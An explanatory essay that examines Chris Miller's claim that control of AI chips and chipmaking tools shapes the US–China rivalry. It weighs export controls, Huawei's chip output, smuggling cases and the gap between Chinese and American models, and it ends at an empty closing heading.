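# Chris Miller on computing power in the AI competition between the United States and China

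## Why Miller treats computing power as a source of national power

Chris Miller is a historian at the Fletcher School, Tufts University's graduate school of international affairs. His earlier books covered the Soviet and Russian economy and Russian foreign policy. *Chip War* (2022), a history of the semiconductor industry, reached a much wider audience. It came out a few days before the US government placed sweeping limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and Tufts describes the book as required reading in the Biden administration. Miller also does commercial work in the field, and his website mentions a role at the consultancy Greenmantle and advice to semiconductor startups.

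The book's thesis is that computing power now matters to international rivalry as steel and aluminum did in the Second World War and atomic weapons did in the Cold War. In the introduction, which the newsletter publisher Porter & Co. reprinted as *The Revolution's Frail Foundation* (2024), Miller writes that computing power "may well" determine the contest between the United States and China. Computing power for AI, or compute, depends on how many chips are in use, how fast they calculate and how much memory they have. Miller makes his case across a book, lectures and interviews, never as a list, but put in order it runs like this:

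1. Advanced AI needs large amounts of compute.
2. Large amounts of compute need advanced chips.
3. Only a few companies, in a few countries, can make those chips and the machines that produce them.
4. Governments with authority over those companies can decide who gets compute, and so gain leverage over everyone who needs it.
5. Leadership in AI brings military strength and political influence.

A government might control the entire supply of chips and still gain little if AI matters less to armies and diplomacy than Miller expects.

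### Why AI needs chips that few companies can make

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model's predictions fit a body of data, such as most of the text on the internet. During inference, computers run the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both training and inference use computing power, or compute. Researchers have found that models improve predictably as they are trained with more compute and data, a pattern described by scaling laws. The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both takes about four times the compute.

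Miller relies heavily on the scaling laws. In *Chip War 2.0* (2024), a lecture at the World Knowledge Forum in South Korea, he attributed most advances in AI to training on more data, which takes more compute. He returned to the point at Carnegie Mellon University on February 26, 2026. Regan (2026) reports in *Chips and Chokepoints* that Miller had asked ChatGPT how AI works and got an answer about models, data and architecture that left out computing power. He considers computing power the primary driver of AI's growth, and the largest American technology companies were struggling to buy enough of it. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an essay from a Georgetown University research center, also describes compute as an ingredient of AI that policy debates often neglect, and as a point of leverage between nations.

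Miller draws a somewhat stronger conclusion from the scaling laws than they support. The laws describe how performance improves with more compute under a given training method. A developer with a better method can reach the same result with fewer chips, so the record of Chinese models matters a great deal to his argument.

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers designed them to draw images for video games, which requires many simple calculations at the same time. AI requires the same kind of calculation. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market. In 2024 Miller estimated that developers trained 90 percent of advanced AI systems on its chips, with Google's as the main exception. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and has very fast connections to it. The processor must read the model's numbers from memory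 repeatedly as it produces an answer, so slow memory leaves it idle, which is a particular problem in inference.

Nvidia manufactures none of its own chips and instead sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. Morris Chang founded the largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), in 1987, and promised customers that it would never compete with them by designing chips itself. Miller told the journalist Ezra Klein in *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World* (2023) that this put TSMC ahead, because a foundry that serves many customers makes more chips, learns from the production data and spreads its costs more widely. Smaller rivals then fall further behind.

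TSMC in turn needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes commercially. Lithography projects a pattern of circuits onto silicon, using optics like a microscope in reverse, and light-sensitive chemicals help carve the pattern into the surface. Finer patterns require light of a shorter wavelength. Visible light has a wavelength of several hundred nanometers, or billionths of a meter, while EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometers. They create it by firing a laser at tiny drops of tin until the drops explode into plasma. The machines took about three decades to develop, and the most advanced cost over $300 million each.

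Miller thinks anyone copying an EUV lithography machine would find it harder to make the machine reliable than to reproduce any single part. According to *Chip War*, the laser alone has 457,329 components. If each failed just once a year, the laser would break down about every seventy seconds.

### Chips and oil

Miller often sets chips beside oil, the commodity that most people associate with geopolitical power. He told Hugo Scott-Gall, who interviewed him for the investment firm William Blair, that chips are the more politically influential of the two because their production is so much more concentrated. These are the figures he gave there and in the introduction to *Chip War*:

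| Supplier | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 37% | the world's new computing power each year |
| Taiwan | 90% | the most advanced semiconductors |
| Two South Korean companies | 44% | memory chips |
| ASML | 100% | EUV lithography machines |
| OPEC, the oil exporters' group | 40% | oil production |
| Saudi Arabia | 10–15% | oil production |

The comparison with oil is looser than it seems. In these figures, from around 2022, Taiwan's 37 percent is slightly below OPEC's 40, and the 90 percent covers only the most advanced chips, while Saudi Arabia's share covers all oil. The lack of substitutes is a better argument for Miller's view. A refinery that loses one supplier of crude can usually find another, at a price, but a chipmaker that loses ASML cannot buy an EUV machine from anyone else.

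Chips also last longer than oil, which reduces a chip supplier's power. An importer burns its oil within months, whereas an AI chip works for years. Miller allowed for this when he told Klein that China's existing stock of AI chips would delay the effect of American restrictions by a couple of years.

At Carnegie Mellon, Miller said that no country could produce even "a moderately advanced chip on its own." He meant the whole supply chain, including the design software, purified materials and tools as well as the factory at the end. The United States has the largest share of the industry but still relies on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical links. Miller made the same point to Europeans in an October 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs, written with John R. Allen, a retired US general who works with the think tank GLOBSEC. *Europe Is Losing the Chips Race* dismissed a purely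 European supply chain as a fantasy.

### Who holds the leverage

Concentration in the chip industry does not translate simply into American power, because many of the supply chain's chokepoints lie outside the United States. The country is home to Nvidia, most of the specialized software for designing chips, and three of the five leading makers of chipmaking tools; the other two are Dutch and Japanese. It needs allies for the rest. Miller calls the resulting power "weaponized interdependence," a term from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state at the center of a trading network can coerce a rival that depends on the network by cutting it off, though many people once expected such dependence to keep the peace.

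*Chip War* opens with the US government's 2020 decision to bar Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, from buying advanced chips made with American technology. Huawei had to give up entire product lines as a result. The ban used export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it. Miller (2025) writes in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI* that later controls have aimed more broadly to slow China's chip industry and preserve the American lead in computing for AI.

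The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan also makes the United States vulnerable. In *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, Miller told David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations that Taiwan makes almost all the GPUs that run AI in data centers, and that losing the island's output would cause the worst disruption to manufacturing since the Great Depression. Beijing claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Washington can keep Taiwanese chips from China, but a Chinese blockade could cut off the supply to every country, severely harming China's own factories.

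Miller values an American lead in AI partly for the political influence it would bring, and he bases this largely on the example of telecommunications. American officials feared that Huawei's cheap equipment would become the backbone of other countries' networks and that China's influence would grow with it. When the economist Mark Kamlet asked him at Carnegie Mellon what an American "win" would look like, Miller described deploying AI quickly and turning it into productivity growth. He also wanted American firms to stay at the front of the industry so that the country would keep its influence over regulation, and he wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster than their competitors while preserving global stability. Much of this depends on how well a country uses AI, so a country that owned most of the world's AI chips could still fall short if its businesses or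 army were slow to change.

### The Cold War precedent

Miller draws on Soviet history for the military part of his argument. He told Scott-Gall that *Chip War* grew out of the question of why Soviet engineers, who had built atomic weapons and put people into space, could not produce the precision weapons that were changing the balance of power by the end of the Cold War. He concluded that the reason was chips.

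The American military and space programs were the chip industry's first large customers because they needed computers small enough to fly. *Chip War* reports that a fifth of all integrated circuits sold in 1965 went into the Minuteman II nuclear missile. During the Vietnam War, humidity and rough landings kept breaking the hand-soldered vacuum tubes in American guided missiles, and the chipmaker Texas Instruments developed a cheap guided bomb, the Paveway, with sturdier electronics. In the late 1970s William Perry, who ran research at the Pentagon, funded weapons that used the American advantage in microelectronics to offset the Soviet Union's greater numbers of tanks and troops. Soviet commanders noticed when Paveway bombs helped decide the air war against Iraq in 1991.

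Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, tried to keep up with the United States by acquiring and copying American chips, with the help of a large espionage effort. Soviet factories produced working copies, but five to ten years late. That delay was ruinous because, under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A chip five years behind has less than a fifth as many transistors as a current one, and a chip ten years behind has about a thirtieth. The Soviets first tested a missile guidance computer with integrated circuits in 1971, when the United States had been using them for most of a decade. The Soviets also had almost no consumer market to pay for progress and no foreign suppliers to draw on, whereas Japan had both and caught up.

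Stealing a chip was not enough to learn how to make another one, since engineers held much of that knowledge. Miller therefore gives great weight to skilled people. He told his Carnegie Mellon audience that the movement of talent from China to the United States had been China's greatest loss and America's greatest win. In *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, an interview with the economics blog Noahpinion, he proposed a visa program specifically for semiconductor workers from China.

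In a review of *Chip War*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2024) doubts that the Soviet record is so clear, noting that American intelligence agencies disagreed about it. In the mid-1980s, the National Security Agency found keystroke loggers hidden inside electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow, and their circuits impressed the agency's engineers. Declassified CIA reports estimated that the Soviet military obtained the foreign equipment it needed, at very high cost, while civilian industry went short. Flamm also finds it inconsistent that Miller thinks historians overstate the effect of Western export controls on the Soviet Union, yet describes such controls as a potentially devastating weapon against China, and he asks what changed.

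Chip sellers are probably far easier to police now than in 1965, because there are fewer of them. By Flamm's figures, 17 American companies made integrated circuits that year, and a production line cost about $1 million. Today three firms in the world compete at the leading edge, and a line costs around $15 billion.

His point about priorities is harder for Miller to answer. If Moscow could reserve its best chips for the armed forces, Beijing can do the same. Whether that would be enough depends on how many chips are needed. A bugged typewriter needs a handful, while Miller says Elon Musk was gathering more than 100,000 GPUs for a single AI data center in 2024.

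### Whether armies need advanced chips

David P. Goldman disputes the military claim in *Chipperdämmerung*, a hostile review published in Law & Liberty in January 2023. He writes that older chips run the missiles and satellite sensors that already give China a decisive advantage within about 1,000 kilometers of its coast. He counts some 2,000 advanced missiles on shore, 1,000 modern aircraft and sixty submarines, and he thinks technology controls have no bearing on whether America can defend Taiwan in the foreseeable future. He draws a comparison with nineteenth-century railways, whose reach mattered more to armies than whether the trains ran at 40 or 70 miles an hour.

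Miller accepts much of this. He told Noahpinion that most of the chips in tanks and missiles are low-end, and that losing any single type of chip would not make China's military modernization "grind to a halt." Engineers can design around a missing part, but the result performs worse, uses more power or is less reliable. He compares a weapon to a new car, which may contain a thousand chips. Most do simple jobs such as moving the windows, but the driver-assistance system needs much better ones and also relies on advanced chips in distant data centers.

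Miller's main military example is the rockets that Ukraine fires from American HIMARS launchers. Finding a target before it moves is harder than steering the rocket, and it takes satellites, intercepted signals and a great deal of computing to separate the useful information from the noise. A missile that has to dodge defenses while the enemy jams its GPS signal also needs more sophisticated chips on board. In their Foreign Affairs essay, Miller and Allen write that both sides in Ukraine send masses of data to cloud computers, where AI tools use it to identify targets for units in the field.

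Much of the disagreement between Goldman and Miller is about timing. Goldman describes the forces China already has. Miller defended the controls to Noahpinion as one of the few ways to influence Chinese military and intelligence capabilities over five to ten years, while armed forces were still experimenting with AI. Goldman could therefore be right about a war over Taiwan in 2023 even if Miller is right about one in 2033.

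For that later war, though, Miller offers plausible examples but no measurements. He admits that less is known about American drone programs than about self-driving cars, and he does not say how many advanced chips the targeting in Ukraine required or how much worse it would have gone with fewer. There is some evidence that China expects to need advanced chips. Miller told the Carnegie Mellon audience that Chinese procurement documents record large purchases of GPUs, and Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* predicts that Chinese companies will keep using leading American compute in the short term, especially for training, if they want to stay competitive.

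In the same lecture, Miller mentioned that Russia appears to be using open-source models for intelligence work. This complicates his argument, because anyone can download such a model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. An army with little compute can therefore get some of the benefit of models that others paid to train. Nobody in this debate has worked out how much of the benefit it can get, or how long that would last against an opponent with better models and many more chips to run them on.

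## How limits on chipmaking tools restrict China's supply of AI chips

In 2018 the US government began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an EUV lithography machine to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, which the Chinese state partly owns. The Dutch blocked the sale. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, Miller traces the current phase of export controls to that episode. He thinks limits on chipmaking tools have held China back more than the later limits on chips.

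The October 2022 rules were the first to aim openly at AI. Miller attributes the change to officials who had followed the scaling laws and saw how much progress in AI depended on chips. The Commerce Department required licenses for the fastest AI chips and for the tools a Chinese factory would need to make its own. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar limits in 2023.

The 2022 rules set limits on a chip's calculating speed and on the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on link speed. It set a limit of 4,800 on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800.

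In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export limits. In a 2026 study of Huawei's chip production, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months before the limits took effect.

### What SMIC might have become

Miller judges the effect of the tool limits by imagining a world without them. In that world, SMIC receives its first EUV machine in 2019 and later buys many more. The Chinese government gives it more public money, and SMIC overtakes Samsung and Intel to become second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. Western companies then invest less because they expect SMIC to drive down their profits.

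The only documented part of this scenario is that SMIC was about to get one machine and the Dutch stopped it. Miller qualifies everything after that with "probably" or "likely." It is easy to believe that SMIC would have bought more machines, since one cannot supply a large factory. It is less clear that the state would have spent more than it actually has, because China has also spent heavily on its chip industry under the controls. The rise to second place is the most doubtful step, because Samsung and Intel both own EUV machines and neither has come close to TSMC. Miller does offer a parallel for the effect on Western investment. He says Chinese expansion has already had this effect in simpler chips, where China buys tools freely.

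Huawei's history is stronger evidence that manufacturing holds China back. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei's first Ascend AI chip, made by TSMC, had better specifications than the leading Nvidia chip of its day. The American ban of 2020 then cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse. Huawei's designers were as good as before, but SMIC lacked the tools to replace TSMC.

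### Counting the chips

Miller's essay compares several sources of supply. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The table lists this number with Miller's other figures and Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's sales.

| Supply | Quantity | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2025, as Lutnick forecast it | 200,000 | chips |
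| Downgraded Nvidia chips that China legally imported in 2024 | about 1 million | chips |
| TSMC's output for Huawei through a shell company, until 2024 | over 2 million | probably dies |
| Nvidia's worldwide sales in 2025 | 4.5 million | chips |

Miller calls the 2 million "chips," but they were almost certainly dies, the pieces of silicon from which a finished chip is assembled. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made at TSMC. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies, so 2 million dies would make at most 1 million 910Cs, and 2.9 million would make at most 1.45 million. Miller's conclusion that the shell company supplied Huawei with more chips than China's own factories did still holds, because 1 million 910Cs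 is five times Lutnick's figure for a year of Huawei's production.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips also have two dies each, so a count of Nvidia's dies would be well above 4.5 million.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. McGuire inferred about 300,000 from a Bloomberg report and thought Lutnick's number was in the right range. Some of the gap may come from the stockpile. A chip that Huawei assembles from Taiwanese dies and Korean memory counts toward its output but is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

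Even an accurate chip count makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is, because Huawei's chips are much slower. Epoch AI therefore converts each company's output into the number of H100s that could do the same arithmetic. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, or about 0.6 per chip. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s, or 3.9 per chip. By these estimates, Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much computing power.

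That comparison covers only calculating speed. The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's strongest chip, calculates about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 but reads from memory half as fast, so the gap is smaller in work that depends on memory, including much of inference. However, Huawei's immature software probably makes its chips slower in use than their specifications indicate.

### Memory and lithography in 2026

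Epoch AI expects Huawei to nearly double its output in 2026, but Huawei's own plans may be more modest. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies for the year, including inventory, enough for only about 800,000 two-die chips.

Either way, much of the growth depends on parts that China cannot yet make in quantity. Epoch AI breaks down its estimate for 2026 by the memory in each chip:

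| Memory | Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei will then depend on China's largest memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a smaller firm called XMC, and whatever it can smuggle. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to expand from 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's.

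SMIC's processor factories are a less immediate constraint than they were. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calculated that 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. But Huawei has to share that capacity. Smartphone chips use the same production lines, as does Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that hopes to make half a million chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

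The lack of EUV machines lowers both the quality of China's chips and the share that work. SMIC prints fine patterns by passing each wafer through older machines several times, which is slow and adds chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Huawei can compensate with larger dies, but large dies fail more often. If defects land at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* that work is about *e*^(−*DA*). In Epoch AI's example, a defect rate that leaves 70 percent of small phone dies working would leave only 12 percent of the largest AI dies working. This probably explains why Huawei cut its AI dies from about 665 square millimeters to about 400 when it began to rely more on SMIC.

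China is trying to build its own EUV machines, but Epoch AI does not expect results until after 2030.

### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics argue that this pressure will help create the Chinese industry that Washington wants to prevent. *True security and competitiveness come from openness and cooperation* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, called the controls "self-defeating" after a House committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten limits on chipmaking tools, especially tools from allied countries.

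The argument is plausible because Huawei had little reason to bring its most demanding work to SMIC while it could use TSMC. Now it has no choice, and SMIC gains a large customer with excellent engineers. According to The Decoder, Huawei has also launched a toolmaking company, SiCarrier, and is expanding its own factories. Software could improve too, as Chinese AI developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults for Huawei to fix.

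Miller argues that limits on chipmaking tools helped preserve Chinese demand for American chips. In his view, a ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but a ban on tools keeps Huawei from making enough chips to serve them. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he cited a review of published estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In the review's median estimates, China's capacity to make the most advanced chips is below 5 percent of the West's in both 2026 and 2027.

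Miller then overreached by taking this to mean that China has "only 5%" of the world's AI compute. Besides the chips it makes, China has chips it imported earlier, chips it smuggles in and, as Miller noted in the same testimony, access to data centers abroad where its companies train models.

The evidence so far favors Miller on production. Chinese companies are trying harder than they would have without the controls, but they remain far behind, and McGuire considers EUV machines the hardest thing on earth for China to reproduce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a more limited claim for the controls, telling Congress that they are "not a panacea" but have bought time. His testimony is quoted in the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*.

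The objection looks stronger for the 2030s. Huawei plans to get around its lack of EUV by stacking two layers of circuits, which it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first stacked phone chip has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area and uses 41 percent less power. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools needed for stacking, which probably added to the plan's appeal. Besi is the leading maker of one kind of bonding machine, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But a large AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. Huawei's first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits in 2028.

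China can also retaliate, and it has chokepoints of its own, including some in older kinds of chips. Miller gave examples on April 30, 2026, when he testified about internet-connected cars to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In his written statement, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), he warned that Chinese software and components could allow Beijing to spy through cars' cameras and microphones or disable vehicles in a crisis. He also wrote that carmakers suffered major disruptions in 2025 when China restricted exports of simple chips made there by the company Nexperia, and again when it limited exports of rare earth magnets.

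The Commerce Department's power to restrict Chinese technology in American products currently rests on an executive order, and Miller asked Congress to write that power into law. He also suggested that the department use it to examine the risks of Chinese equipment in data centers, which was the closest he came to AI in the commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026).

### Smuggling and enforcement

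Miller wrote in July 2025 that the United States had enforced its controls "much less effectively than most observers expected." But in December he told senators that he saw no evidence of smuggling large enough to affect the strategic balance, and that nobody could plausibly smuggle enough chips to build vast data centers. This testimony is hard to reconcile with his own account of the TSMC dies, which Huawei obtained illegally and which supplied more of its chips than Chinese factories did.

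Smuggling looks larger when compared with Huawei's output than with Nvidia's. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), the head of the House committee on China described a $2.5 billion case that the Justice Department had announced in March, potentially the largest export control violation in US history. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a B300, that sum would buy at most about 62,000 chips, since some of the money may have paid for the servers around them. That would be around 1 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, which supports Miller. On paper, though, those chips could do as much arithmetic as 420,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, more than all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

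Smuggled memory is harder to measure. Epoch AI infers the amount from unusual jumps in distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative. In its extreme case for 2028, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it can get from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, and still produces only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. AP reported in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)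 that the company was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, but had found no proof that it smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is also investigating.

Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, which few people outside Nvidia doubted, but does not establish how much. Senators also blamed the officials responsible for stopping it. In the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asks "why our government let him do that." The committee wants an answer from Lutnick, whose department administers the controls. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*, it has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

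## What a shortage of chips does to Chinese AI models and services

In a July 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Miller concluded that the shortage of chips had held China back only in part, though his view of computing power implies that it should have fallen well behind in AI. He wrote that the controls had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models. But they might have limited how many people Chinese companies could serve, and they had kept those companies almost entirely out of the business of supplying AI data centers abroad.

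### How far behind Chinese models are

Miller judged quality by benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, a startup owned by a Chinese hedge fund, scored close to American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Miller gave the test scores more weight than Liang's complaint, though he acknowledged that a gap might open over the next year or two as American companies built much larger clusters of chips.

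The gap between Chinese and American models has not widened much so far. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months.

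Other reports make the gap sound almost closed. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent by October.

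The two sets of figures are more compatible than they seem. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, a gap of about 6 percent of the higher score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the same gap is seven or eight months of progress. Months are the more useful measure because a percentage depends on where the scale happens to start.

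Comparisons of released models may also understate the lag. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes charts from the American company Anthropic that include three unreleased models. The newest, from November, scored well above the best model the company sells. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but nobody has published comparable charts for them.

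### Serving users

Miller was less sure how a chip shortage affects deployment. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it had to restrict access to its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the model. Miller presumed that DeepSeek lacked the chips to meet demand. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, had suggested that chip shortages could slow AI adoption by making inference scarcer or more expensive.

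This was weak evidence, since a sudden success can overwhelm any company, and American companies are short of chips too. The evidence from 2026 is somewhat better. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's whole AI industry. China's dozens of strong developers have to share that supply, which leaves each with fewer chips, though Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, treats their number as an advantage, and it probably does make the industry more resilient.

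Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, looked for signs of which chips six Chinese AI developers use. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, wanted an engineer to speed up inference on Nvidia chips, and in another posting it preferred candidates who knew Huawei's or Cambricon's chips. The researchers' best guess is that Chinese companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models. That would let them save their Nvidia chips for that training, which Huawei's chips handle worst.

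Revenue gives a rough idea of the difference in scale. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the annualized AI revenue of six leading Chinese companies at $11 billion in total, against $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Chips cannot explain all of the gap, because Chinese companies also charge less, and many of their models are open-weight, so users can run them without paying the developer. For example, a bank in Brazil that runs a Chinese model on its own Nvidia chips adds to China's influence without using any of China's compute. Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, earned 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own equipment, which helps a company that has too few chips.

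### AI infrastructure abroad

Miller gave only one example of a plan to use Chinese AI chips in a foreign data center. Malaysia announced that it would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but its government later retracted the announcement. Elsewhere outside China, he wrote, companies had built AI infrastructure overwhelmingly with Western chips. He attributed this partly to the quality of Nvidia's chips and software and partly to export controls, which left Huawei with few chips to sell.

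Huawei makes more chips now, but still too few for Chinese developers, so it probably has little left to export. Malaysia's decision to drop an order for 3,000 Huawei AI chips is poor evidence of this, however, because Huawei makes that many in less than a day at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026. A shortage can explain why Huawei does not equip large data centers across Southeast Asia, but Malaysia's decision must have had other causes.

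Chinese companies can sell AI services abroad without supplying the hardware. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer known for its companion chatbots, earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China, according to Wu and colleagues, and was recruiting in San Francisco, Singapore, Dubai and London. Miller's measure tracks who supplies the machines, so it is little help in determining whose models run on them.

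### Idle chips and cautious spending

Some evidence from the Chinese market suggests that chips are not in short supply. Miller cited media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be unused. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview recorded shortly before 2025, he said that GPUs reportedly cost less to rent in China than in the United States, and that China's large technology companies, apart from ByteDance, had not raised their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google or Microsoft had.

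Miller took the low rents to mean either that China was not short of GPUs or that demand was weaker than people assumed. He suggested three reasons for the low spending. Companies might fear that a chatbot would say something embarrassing about Xi Jinping, doubt that customers would pay, or still be wary after the government's crackdown on technology companies a few years earlier. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND who took part in the same interview, added that China has much less venture capital willing to gamble on enormous data centers.

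Bad management could account for many of the idle chips. State-owned telecoms companies and other state firms had bought large numbers of chips and, in Miller's view, often ran their data centers very poorly. Many medium-sized centers were too unreliable to serve AI models to large numbers of users. Miller also raised the possibility that the controls caused some of the waste by convincing Chinese leaders that AI chips were important, which encouraged state firms to buy chips they had no use for. He called the evidence for this weak.

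Idle chips and a real shortage can exist together. A developer training a large model needs thousands of fast chips in one place, with good connections and working software, and a few hundred older chips in a provincial data center are no help. Low rents for the older chips would then be weak evidence about the supply of fast ones. Chinese startups' plans in 2026 fit this explanation. DeepSeek was hiring staff for a data center in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot and MiniMax were also planning their own. They would be unlikely to take on that expense if existing data centers were adequate.

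### From training to inference

In 2022 the case for controls was mainly about training. Reasoning models changed this, starting with OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and their answers improve with more compute. Heim gave the example of a model that used to respond in one second and now takes ten. The chips are unavailable to anyone else during that time, so the same data center serves about a tenth as many people.

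Miller asked Heim whether this changed the reason for the controls. He said that regulators concerned about training can point to a particular kind of AI they do not want China to train, but if the concern is the infrastructure to run one model for a million purposes, "it becomes more about productivity and less about discrete national security use cases." Heim replied that it depended, and that training still mattered because larger models also tend to reason better. But he said the December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory probably hurt deployment more than training, although he did not think the official documents gave that as the reason.

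Miller's observation is awkward for supporters of the controls, because most of the damage falls on ordinary businesses. Limits on inference capacity probably do more damage than limits on training, since a country can copy a finished model but still needs chips to run it. But a government short of chips can give its armed forces priority, as Moscow did, and make hospitals, banks and factories wait. The United States would then be holding back China's economy in general, a much larger aim than denying it certain weapons and a harder one to defend to allies.

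Heim described one way inference affects security more directly. AI models increasingly help engineers do AI research, so a company with ten times the compute can in effect employ ten times as many AI researchers. Having fewer users also reduces a company's revenue, which leaves it less money to buy chips for the next model.

### How quickly better methods make up for fewer chips

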